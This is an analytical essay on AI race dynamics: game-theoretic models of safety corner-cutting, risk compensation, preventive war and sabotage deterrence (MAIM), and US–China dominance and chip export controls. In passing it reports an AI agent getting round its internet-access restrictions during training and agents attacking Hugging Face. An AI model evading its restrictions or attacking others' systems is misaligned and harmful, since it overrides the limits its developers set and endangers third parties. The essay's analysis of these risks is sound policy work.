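In this version, the runner-up never wins, but the leader takes less care when the runner-up is close behind. Halving the enmity between rivals offsets the effect of halving the gap, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging projects.

More teams usually raise the risk of catastrophe. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. The exception is a race in which each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In such a race, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence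 in 37 countries, though most countries couldn't afford to compete at the frontier.

The strangest result is that more information can increase the risk. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities that range from 0 to 2, the formulas give no risk if the teams know nothing, even about themselves. The risk is 33% if each team knows its own capability, and 42% if both know everything. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that total ignorance was close to the real situation of AI researchers, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. This is much less true of companies that now release several models a year.

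### Luck and secrecy

Armstrong and colleagues (2013) assume that the highest score always wins. This makes even the smallest lead very valuable, which causes much of the danger. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. In its model, a setting called decisiveness determines how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's has a 55% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1, 77% at 6 and 98% at 20. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case, in which the state with the higher score has a 100% chance.

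Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that luck plays a smaller part in who wins. If luck mostly decides the winner, states gain little by giving up safety and are reluctant to do it. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this pattern in the atomic bomb project. Early on, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing their results openly. As the uncertainty shrank, the United States spent heavily and went ahead with the first test, although Edward Teller had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. This history fits the model, but it can't show that decisiveness was the cause, because the war with Germany was getting more serious over the same period.

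Luck also changes how information affects safety. If two states learn that they are far apart, the one behind has little to gain from cutting corners, and the one ahead can be careful without much risk of losing. If they learn that they are level, both have a strong incentive to cut corners. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below about 6, and more dangerous above it.

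This complicates an argument Sarah Kreps makes in the RAND collection she wrote with colleagues. She thinks the main danger is a long period in which states can't tell how close their rivals are to AGI, so a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, transparency helps unless a small lead decides everything, which is what people who expect a decisive strategic advantage predict. But Kreps is mostly worried about wars that start by miscalculation, and the model covers only accidents with the technology itself, so transparency could easily make war less likely and accidents more likely.

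The basic version of the model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, which is too optimistic for military AI. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions matter too, both sides became less careful, because each state's precautions partly protected its rival and did less to protect the state itself. This version seems closer to reality, since armed forces on both sides are likely to deploy their systems whether or not they are ahead.

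### When safety research doesn't make a race safer

The obvious remedy is to make the technology safer. Rendall and colleagues favour sharing safety research even with rivals, since no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. They point out that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If competitors are holding back from the riskiest technologies, research that makes those technologies safer may lead them to stop holding back. This effect, called risk compensation, can cancel some or all of the safety benefit of the research.

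In a hypothetical example, a navy can choose between an older targeting system with a 2% chance of causing a disaster and a more powerful one with a 30% chance. It picks the older system. Researchers then halve the risk of the powerful one, and the navy decides that 15% is tolerable and switches. The chance of disaster has risen from 2% to 15%. If researchers had cut the risk to 1%, everyone would have been better off. Halving the risk would also have helped if the navy had already been using the powerful system. The research can increase the danger only when it leads a state to give up a safer system.

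*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents a milder version of risk compensation in a model of competing AI laboratories. When safety work became 25% more productive, the racing laboratories raised the share of their resources going into research from 50% to 61%. Across the cases with more productive safety work, this extra speed cancelled 26% to 34% of the safety gain, but risk still fell every time. The percentages depend on the inputs chosen for the model, so they don't indicate how much of the gain real laboratories would lose, but the results show that risk compensation need not eliminate the benefit. A reasonable policy would be to share safety research freely when rivals are already deploying dangerous systems, and to consider sharing more carefully when fear of accidents is restraining them.

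*Safety Not Guaranteed* also disagrees with the 2013 model about whether a wide gap is safe. If the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is too weak to have a chance, that state waits, and the risk rises if it catches up. But a very hostile and fairly capable state that is behind will gamble on a technology it doesn't understand, and the risk falls if it catches up. The models differ because in *Safety Not Guaranteed* a state that is behind can still win by deploying early, whereas in the 2013 model with full information it always loses. This matters for the argument that a responsible state should win first and spend its lead on safety, because the lead may provoke a rival to gamble.

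A little experimental evidence supports the idea of the desperate laggard. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that a player's position in the race, the opponent's behaviour and the first round all influenced unsafe choices. These findings came from exploratory analysis that was not preregistered. The race was also short, and an accident harmed only the player who caused it, so the experiment didn't test how people treat a shared danger.

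### How AI companies have behaved

All these models predict that close competitors will be less careful. The best-documented close competitors in frontier AI are companies, and Miles Brundage writes in the RAND collection that corner-cutting is already visible among them.

Anthropic's conduct fits the 2013 model quite well. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to the model's rule that a leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. But the policy is only a statement of intent, and a company that won't pause alone may still spend heavily on safety in other ways.

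OpenAI's conduct fits less well. In September 2026 it paused training of its most capable models, despite having close rivals. According to the Press Trust of India, it did so because an agent had got round restrictions on its internet access during training. In the simplest models of a race, each team picks a safety level once and then finds out whether there is a disaster. OpenAI got a warning and could stop before anything worse happened. It also had selfish reasons to stop, since an agent that breaks its restrictions can get its owner into legal trouble. The pause is good evidence that developers sometimes respond to an obvious danger despite competition, but much weaker evidence about how they respond to dangers that give no warning.

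Military customers can push suppliers the other way. The clearest public case is the dispute over autonomous weapons that led the US government to ban Anthropic briefly. That dispute was about what the customer could do with the models, not how carefully the company trained or tested them. Even so, this one case is enough for suppliers to learn that they can lose a customer by restricting how their models are used.

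Companies are imperfect evidence about states, because some differences between them could make states race harder than companies and others could make them race less hard. A company that loses a race loses money, but a state may fear losing its independence, so its enmity is probably higher. Companies also answer to courts, and a government can order all of them to slow down together, which nobody can do to governments. But a state can't go bankrupt from delaying a product by six months. Companies' conduct supports the general claim that a rival's position affects how cautious a competitor thinks it can be, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be between the United States and China.

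### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues think it is far from clear that a race to superintelligence is under way. They don't see the secrecy or the technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race. At least in public, China isn't obviously talking or acting as if it were trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that "US-associated actors" had constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is in such a race. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in exaggerating the threat. Even the US government has not consistently acted as if it were racing, since it has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

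The evidence that China is also interested in superintelligence is weaker. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence and that some Americans had noticed. Such talk doesn't establish that China has a state programme, but it weakens the claim that only Americans are interested. Recorded Future's evidence that the PLA is interested in generative AI for intelligence work shows that China is competing in military AI, but a country can want better intelligence software without trying to build a superintelligence.

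China's public restraint isn't strong evidence either. A government that was behind and feared sabotage or tighter limits on its chip imports would have good reason to keep quiet. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that other states could easily observe. If so, a large project is unlikely to stay completely secret, but other states might still not know what a visible data centre is training.

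The public evidence favours Rendall and colleagues on the narrow question. China is competing in AI, including military AI, but there is no good public evidence that the state is trying to reach superintelligence first. This judgment rests largely on a lack of evidence, so a single credible report of such a programme could overturn it.

Misjudging a rival's intentions could have serious consequences. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that is 90% sure it can control a superintelligence and sees a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. If the government considers Chinese dominance at least as bad as losing control, it will build, accepting a 10% risk to avoid a 20% one. If it put the chance of China going ahead at 5%, it would hold back. The decision depends on an estimate of Chinese intentions that nobody can make with much precision.

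Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold, even if it isn't racing now. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a similar case involving missiles. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by rapidly building more missiles. When it discovered the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. It kept building, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000.

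## How fear of a rival's lead can cause attack or sabotage

A state that expects to lose a race can speed up, attack while it is still strong, or sabotage its rival's work. Attack or sabotage can make sense even to a government that dislikes war and understands its rival perfectly, so this danger is harder to remove than simple mistrust.

### Why a declining state might fight

War is wasteful, so two states should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. Suppose a state has a 60% chance of winning all of a disputed territory, and a war would cost each side 5% of the territory's value. The state can expect a net 55% from war, so it would accept any larger share. Its rival can expect a net 35%, so it would concede any share below 65%. Both therefore prefer any split between those two figures to war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons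 why states sometimes fail to make such a deal.

One problem is that states have secrets and reasons to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Japan knew that its army was much better than Russia believed. If Japan had said so, Russia would have thought it was bluffing, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. A state with a secret cyberweapon has the same problem, because demonstrating the weapon shows the enemy which flaw to fix.

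The other answer is that states can't commit themselves to future restraint. A two-period version of Fearon's model shows why this matters. Two states divide a prize worth 1 in each period. The declining state has a chance q1 of winning a war now and q2 of winning one later. War reduces its gains by c per period. It weights the second period by d, so d = 1 means that the second period counts as much as the first. A war now decides who gets the prize in both periods, so it is worth (q1 − c)(1 + d) to the declining state.

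If the state waits, the most its rival can offer today is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period the rival is stronger, and will offer only just enough to prevent a war, which is q2 − c. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + d(q2 − c). The declining state fights if:

(q1 − c)(1 + d) > 1 + d(q2 − c)

The table uses q1 = 0.6, c = 0.05 and d = 1.

| Chance of winning later (q2) | Value of fighting now | Most it can get by waiting | Choice |
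|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.25 | Waits |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.05 | Fights |

With these numbers, the state fights if it expects its chance of winning to fall below 15%.

There is always a deal that both states would prefer to war. If the declining state kept 60% of the prize in both periods, it would get 1.2, which is more than it gets by fighting. Its rival would get 0.8, compared with 0.7 from a war now. But once the rival has a 90% chance of winning, a war in the second period is worth 0.85 to it, and it will no longer settle for 0.4. Both states can see this in advance, so the declining state can't rely on its rival's promise to keep to the deal.

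Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept from a stronger rival, not because it expects an attack later. In the trust dilemma, two states that were sure of each other's good intentions could both relax, but here they may know each other's intentions exactly and still fight. Assurances that an American superintelligence would be benevolent are therefore of limited use to the Chinese government, which would still have to bargain with a much stronger country.

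*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) finds the same mechanism behind several kinds of conflict, including preventive wars, surprise attacks and civil wars. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides save by avoiding a fight. In one example, the states are very patient and the declining state keeps everything that peace saves. If war would destroy 10% of what is at stake, the declining state fights when its chance of victory would otherwise fall by more than about 11 percentage points. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough to make it fight. Nuclear weapons should therefore make preventive war between great powers much less attractive, if both sides expect to suffer the damage.

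Powell adds a cause of war that does not require a shift in power. A state may attack if deterring its rival forever would be a greater burden than one attempt to remove the threat. An AI race that took up a growing share of national income every year could eventually have this effect, though the spending would have to be extremely high for the burden to compare with that of a nuclear war.

### Applying the model to AI

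*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that both of his causes of war, especially commitment problems, significantly raise the risk that states will fight before one of them builds it. The argument is sound if the model's assumptions hold, but some of them are doubtful for AI.

The calculation assumes, for example, that the declining state is certain about the future. Suppose instead that it thinks its chance of winning will either fall to 10% or stay at 60%. With the other numbers unchanged, it should fight only if it is more than 90% sure that its chance will fall. A government that is only worried about superintelligence is much less sure than that. But the calculation treats a gamble as worth its average outcome, and leaders who think their country's survival is at stake may not be willing to gamble.

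In the model, war also settles the dispute permanently, but an attack on AI development might only delay the rival's progress. If the rival rebuilds its data centres within two years and is furious about the attack, the attacker has fought a war without preventing its own decline.

The model also treats the power shift as fixed. Fearon points out that a rising state may have an incentive to limit or give away some of its new strength to avoid an attack. In the old European balance of power, states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains. A leader in AI could similarly slow down or share its technology, but this would help only if the rival could verify that it had done so.

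Germany's fear of Russia in 1914 fits the theory only in part. Russian military power was growing fast. Even if Russia never attacked, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans and endangered Germany's ally Austria-Hungary, and no one could have enforced a Russian promise to hold back. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but he doubts that it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way.

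### Arms races and war in the historical record

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to measure whether arms races lead to war by examining 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965. Of the 28 disputes that took place during an arms race, 23 ended in war (82%), compared with three of the other 71 (4%).

Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look*, objected that Wallace had split the world wars into many two-country disputes and so counted a few wars many times. Wallace's index could also count a one-sided build-up as an arms race. Diehl merged the linked disputes and required both sides to be arming quickly. In his sample of 86 disputes, only a quarter of those that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and 10 of the 13 wars had no such build-up beforehand.

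Later work found the link again, but in a weaker form. Sample (1997) reanalysed the evidence in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* and found that disputes during mutual build-ups were more likely to escalate. Her later studies found the link among major powers mainly before 1945, which fits the idea that nuclear weapons made leaders more careful. However, major powers have fought few wars with each other since then, so the later evidence is limited.

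These studies started from disputes that had already broken out, so they couldn't show whether arms races also cause disputes. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) identified arms races between strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993 separately from disputes. Rivals in an arms race were more likely to get into disputes and to go to war.

Reverse causation remains a serious problem. Governments that expect a war buy weapons for it, so the expectation of war may be what causes the arms race. Comparing rivals with other rivals helps, because all of them have some reason to arm, but researchers still can't tell which governments privately expected to fight. If both sides are arming because they expect a war over a border, stopping the arms race would not settle the border dispute.

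The data also come from conventional military build-ups, whereas companies do most of the spending on frontier AI and sell mostly to civilians. Neither Wallace's 82% nor even Diehl's 25% is a reliable estimate of the chance that an AI race ends in war. The record is good reason to treat an arms race between rivals as a warning sign, but it doesn't show how much safer they would be if they stopped.

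### Could AI remove second-strike capability?

Nuclear deterrence restrains a declining state only while both sides can retaliate. In his 2025 chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that AGI could end this ability to retaliate, either through a disarming first strike or through an almost perfect defence against nuclear attack.

A disarming strike has to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at nearly the same time. If an attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, there is still a 40% chance that at least one survives, and one submarine can destroy several cities. The attacker would need about a 99.9% chance against each submarine to reduce that risk to 1%.

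Defenders can also make the search harder. Fearon mentions a suggestion that, if AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them. He also cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from so many sensors may be computationally intractable, however capable the AI.

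A country might use cyberattacks to disable a rival's command network without firing a shot. Fearon thinks the disruption would usually be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the rival's weapons or overthrow its government. The rival could also protect its radio messages with encryption and printed tables of random codes.

Even a perfect missile defence would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. A desperate state could also smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities, much as smugglers already bring in drugs.

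Fearon concludes that even a huge economic lead would not let a state conquer a nuclear power. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. He likens a nuclear crisis to an auction in which states bid by accepting risk, so a weaker state that cares more may win.

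Fearon is probably right about a prepared nuclear power with time to respond, but his argument is less reassuring about the months before its countermeasures are ready. AI could improve much faster than a navy can move its submarines or rebuild its communications, and he accepts that the speed of countermeasures would depend on politics and organisation. The independence assumption in the submarine example may also fail, since one breakthrough in detection could expose the whole fleet at once.

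Fearon acknowledges that trying to restore the ability to retaliate could create new dangers. A state that hid nuclear bombs in foreign cities might restore its deterrent, but it would also have to stop anyone from stealing or accidentally detonating them.

Partial improvements in attack would matter most in a crisis. In the earlier dispute, each side would lose 5% of the prize by fighting. If striking first raised the state's chance of victory from 60% to 70%, it would want at least 65% of the prize to hold back. If being struck first lowered its chance to 50%, its rival would concede no more than 55%. No peaceful division would then satisfy both. Fearon found in 1995 that even the leaders of 1914 did not think their situation ruled out every deal, and he thinks first-strike advantages more often raise the risk of war by narrowing the range of deals both sides would accept.

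Losses from a nuclear war would be far greater than 5%, which leaves much more room to avoid one. But a government might attack if it wrongly believed it could escape those losses. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely even then, and worries more about a crisis in which two governments each fear that the other is about to strike.

### Would faster progress be safer?

Kreps wants a fast, open race to AGI to shorten the period of uncertainty. She compares this period to the early nuclear age. Between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and limits, and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

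Her proposal relies on governments seeing some of each other's progress through published tests, computing use and energy consumption, though they would not have to publish their models. Once AGI arrived, she suggests, leaders could use it to simulate the effects of sanctions or a blockade and to anticipate how a rival might interpret a move. Governments and companies could run separate systems but agree on common ways to test them. If the systems' forecasts roughly matched, diplomats could use them as a basis for talks.

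Better information could prevent wars that come from misunderstanding, but not those that come from Fearon's commitment problem, in which a declining state fights because it correctly sees that it is falling behind. Better information might even cause such a war. If Beijing is unsure whether an American project will succeed, it has a reason to wait. A shared forecast that the project will give America a decisive lead next year would remove that reason.

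Powell makes a similar point about the 1930s. Britain and France were uncertain about Hitler's aims and made one concession after another. War came as Britain grew more confident that Hitler wanted more than it was willing to give. The added information made war more likely, but it came too late to prevent the earlier concessions.

A slow shift in power gives two states time to adjust their bargain in small steps, whereas Powell's condition for war is that power shifts too much in a single step. Shortening the ambiguous period, as Kreps would, risks creating such a jump. Fast progress is safer if several states reach AGI at about the same time and can see one another doing it, but it is probably more dangerous if one state gets there well ahead.

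Kreps also assumed in 2025 that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, although its precursors might come sooner. Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect AGI within a decade. If those people are right, much of the acceleration Kreps wanted has happened without the openness she wanted with it. She accepts that a state that reveals its progress may be at a disadvantage if its rival does not, and that authoritarian states might prefer secrecy.

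### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hope to use the fear of a rival's lead to encourage restraint. They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. The name comes from the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could range from secret cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres.

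AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* explains why states would want to stop a rival from building superintelligence. A rival that kept control of it could undermine their security, and one that lost control could endanger everyone. A threat might be enough to stop the project without an attack.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. Nuclear retaliation works as a threat even if it comes too late to save the victim, because it punishes the attacker. The threat of sabotage deters a rival only if the sabotage would prevent it from getting what it wants. A state that expects to reach superintelligence despite a few broken data centres has little reason to be deterred.

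Lowering the cost of sabotage may also make attacks more tempting. In the two-period model, when the cost of fighting falls from 0.05 to 0.01, the declining state attacks if its future chance of winning is below 19%, rather than below 15%. The change is small, but it makes attacks more likely, so MAIM would have to discourage enough dangerous projects to make up for the attacks it encouraged.

#### Detection

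A rival has to know when a project is becoming dangerous, and it can't tell that by looking at a data centre. Karl Mueller, in the RAND collection, expects outsiders to struggle to monitor progress towards AGI with any precision. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), consider poor visibility a major difference from nuclear deterrence, because AI development has no equivalent of a missile launch that everyone can recognise.

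A nervous government might sabotage a harmless commercial model while missing a real bid for dominance in a better-hidden data centre. Detection is therefore a problem even for a state with excellent hackers.

#### Red lines

Almost every leading company wants to build more capable AI, so rivals need to know what counts as an "aggressive bid". Abecassis argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the MAIM proposal must change to meet the conditions for deterrence. Precise red lines would make a threat more believable, but Mueller warns that they would also let a rival safely go right up to them, and that leaders dislike giving up their freedom to decide later.

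Miles Brundage would tie threats to agreed safety and security standards. A state that broke them would first face trade restrictions or lose access to advanced chips, and a coalition would take military action only in extreme cases. The state would then know which rule it had broken and how to comply. This seems considerably safer than leaving each government to decide when a rival has become too successful, though the hard part is getting the two countries to agree on the standards first.

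#### Feasibility

The United States has many data centres, AI companies and power suppliers. Mueller thinks this makes its AI industry difficult to cripple. Small operations might remain secret but would probably do less damage than a large missile strike, whose source would be obvious. Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks alone could stop a rival's programme.

States might reassure a rival by leaving their own data centres exposed to sabotage. Mueller, who traces this idea to Hendrycks and colleagues, points out that it would be difficult in practice, partly because private companies own most of the American infrastructure. It also conflicts with his advice to reduce vulnerabilities that might invite an attack.

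#### Retaliation

Sabotage might begin a series of attacks. A threat to respond in kind may not deter the state that is behind. Mueller compares such a state to a chess player who gives up a rook to take the opponent's queen. If China's best project is two years behind America's, losing both projects is a good trade for China.

To deter sabotage, the leading country would have to threaten something worse than equal damage in return, such as strikes on military bases or the wider economy. Such threats are less believable because carrying them out could lead to a major war. If the leading country also can't prove who broke its computers, it may have to choose between doing nothing and retaliating against a country that denies responsibility. Because the saboteur knows this, the secret attacks that seem least dangerous are also the hardest to deter.

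In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend MAIM by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead into an insurmountable advantage. They think threats of sabotage are likely anyway, and that governments should try to make them stabilising. This is a fair point against critics who compare MAIM with a race in which nobody interferes.

It doesn't show that the threats would lead to restraint. MAIM works best under cooperative security, where rivals agree on red lines, can see whether anyone is crossing them, and can talk after an incident. In open rivalry, each side would prepare to sabotage the other and hope that both draw the same lines. A state seeking dominance has the strongest reason to hide its work and protect it from sabotage, so MAIM would be weakest against the kind of project it is meant to stop.

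### Why a preventive attack may be unlikely

A preventive attack requires leaders to believe both that a rival's AI will soon make them much weaker and that an attack will stop it. Rendall and colleagues think many leaders will doubt the first claim, since superintelligence does not yet exist and sounds like science fiction. This doubt gives them less reason to start a war, though it may also lead them to neglect the risk of losing control of AI.

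The likely targets also have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that appears harmless. They support this by citing *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash. A company training a model looks less threatening than an army gathering at a border, so a government would struggle to explain to its people why it should risk their cities to stop it.

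Some historical cases support this. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but didn't, even though China had not yet tested a bomb. An attack on the Chinese or American AI industry today would be far more dangerous than either.

Mueller suggests that China might not want to stop an American project. It could let American companies do the expensive work, steal or copy the results, and then try to use them better. An attack would interrupt the research China hoped to exploit. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control or use a private company's AGI. Waiting to copy the results makes sense if copying is quick, but it would be disastrous if the first superintelligence could block all later ones.

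These reasons apply less to sabotage than to open war. Leaders tend to avoid large risks when they recognize them, but a deniable cyberattack may not look like one. Mueller warns that a small war can become a big one, and that something even smaller can start a small war. The most likely form of preventive attack is therefore probably an operation that its planners don't consider an attack.

Desperate governments can also take risks they would otherwise avoid. Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, which began a disastrous war because it saw the alternative as worse. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war. They think a government would be most likely to take a similar risk if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.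 A government could enter a crisis there for long-standing reasons and be less willing to back down because of AI.

The likelihood of an attack therefore depends heavily on what leaders expect AI to do. Mueller advises the United States not to oversell AGI's military potential while it is ahead, and to discuss shared risks with China. He admits the government has limited influence over these expectations, because AI companies can attract more investment by promising that their technology will change everything.

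## Dominance by one state and the effect of alliances

Close competition makes developers careless, and a shifting balance of power gives the losing side a motive to attack. Both problems would shrink if one state or coalition got too far ahead for anyone to catch. Many people who want America to win the AI race believe something like this, and scholars of international relations had the idea long before AI.

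### The case for a dominant power

Hegemonic stability theory holds that the world is more stable when one state is strong enough to keep order. It goes back to the economist Charles Kindleberger, who argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the Great Depression was so deep because no country stabilized the world economy. Britain could no longer lend to countries in trouble and keep its markets open to them, and the United States was unwilling to. Robert Gilpin applied similar reasoning to security in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). In his account, a dominant state sets the rules, and other states mostly follow them until one grows strong enough to challenge it. William Wohlforth added in 1999 that a very large lead promotes peace because potential challengers can see that they would fail.

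Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument about AI in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought it would matter enormously for America to lead by a year or two rather than a month or two, because only the longer lead would leave time to stop and fix a safety problem. He also thought that once China could see it was going to lose, Washington could offer it a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting limits on the spread of superintelligence.

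In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies, rather than a single state, would gain the lead in AI. The democracies would secure the chip supply chain, develop AI quickly and keep key equipment away from their adversaries. They would then use their military superiority to pressure other countries and offer them the benefits of AI, until even their rivals found it better to join the coalition than to compete with it.

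There is a serious case that dominance by one state reduces the risk of catastrophe. If very powerful AI is coming anyway, a state with a two-year lead can spend a year on safety and still finish first. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, a large enough lead eliminates the risk of disaster. A clear leader may also be able to impose rules that two equal, suspicious rivals would never agree on. But these benefits depend on the leader staying ahead, using the time well and behaving decently afterwards.

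Amodei had changed his emphasis by September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He argued that AI was speeding up its own development, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have been far more dangerous if they had been more capable. He wanted outside evaluators working inside each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments, to the extent that it could be verified.

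According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he still wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and insisted that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake. So the coalition of 2024 survived, but its purpose had partly changed from building quickly to making it possible to slow down. His follow-up essay in November called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

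### The size of the American lead

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an unsympathetic write-up of the November essay, Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

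Amodei hoped in September that slowing down would provide "an extra year or two" for work on alignment, which means making AI systems act as their developers intend. If America is less than a year ahead, it can't slow down by a year on its own and stay in front. Kumari (2026) points out in *AI slow down* that Amodei accepts that the size of the lead limits how far democracies can slow. A plan to use the lead for a year's slowdown would therefore need China to cooperate by slowing down too.

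These estimates also compare only models that outsiders can test. American companies may be further ahead with unreleased systems, and Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models by November. But a better model is only one part of military strength. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and logistics also matter. A seven-month lead in software can't replace the manufacturing capacity needed to build a navy, and China is strong in manufacturing.

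Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also wrote the paper with Rendall, make the most detailed criticism of the dominance argument in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They doubt that any single step in capability would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. An army with very advanced AI might easily defeat one with today's AI, but not one whose AI is a single generation behind. On their view, the leader would need to be many generations ahead to gain such an advantage.

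A rival has several ways to prevent one state from becoming dominant. It can learn from the leader's public products, including by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. It could also resort to sabotage or steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, the highest of which could withstand a state's best hackers. They put AI companies at level two or three and doubt that any quick fix would get them to four or five.

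The leader might not know how much its rival had stolen. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that went undetected in American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023. A government that thought it was two years ahead could devote a year to safety and then learn that its lead had never exceeded three months.

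An intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, is the best reason to expect a much larger gap. A seven-month lead could be huge if AI made a decade of progress in that time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that rapid self-improvement also makes loss of control more likely, and a state that has lost control of its AI has no advantage. That risk makes dominance less attractive but doesn't make the gap smaller, and a government confident in its engineers will give the gap more weight than the risk.

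### What chip export controls have achieved

The United States has tried to lengthen its lead mainly by limiting China's access to chips. In October 2022, it restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools. Nvidia then designed a slower chip, the H800, to comply with the rules. The US government banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023, after Chinese companies had bought many of them. The Chinese company DeepSeek said it used 2,048 H800s to train the model that made it famous.

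DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and not a lack of money, although people cite the company as proof that the controls failed. Smuggling has weakened the controls. In 2025, the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a best guess of 140,000. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei now wants to limit China's remote access to data centres.

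Controls on chipmaking machines seem to have worked better than controls on chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips, and it has never delivered one to China. These machines are the size of a bus and need constant servicing, so they are much harder to smuggle than chips. Chinese factories have still made fairly advanced chips with older machines, at a higher cost.

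The effect of export controls on the US lead is hard to measure because nobody knows how close China would be without them. The average gap of seven months comes almost entirely from years when controls were in force. The controls have clearly not kept the lead growing, but they may have stopped it from disappearing. The US government has also been inconsistent, and letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China gave up some of the time the earlier rules had gained.

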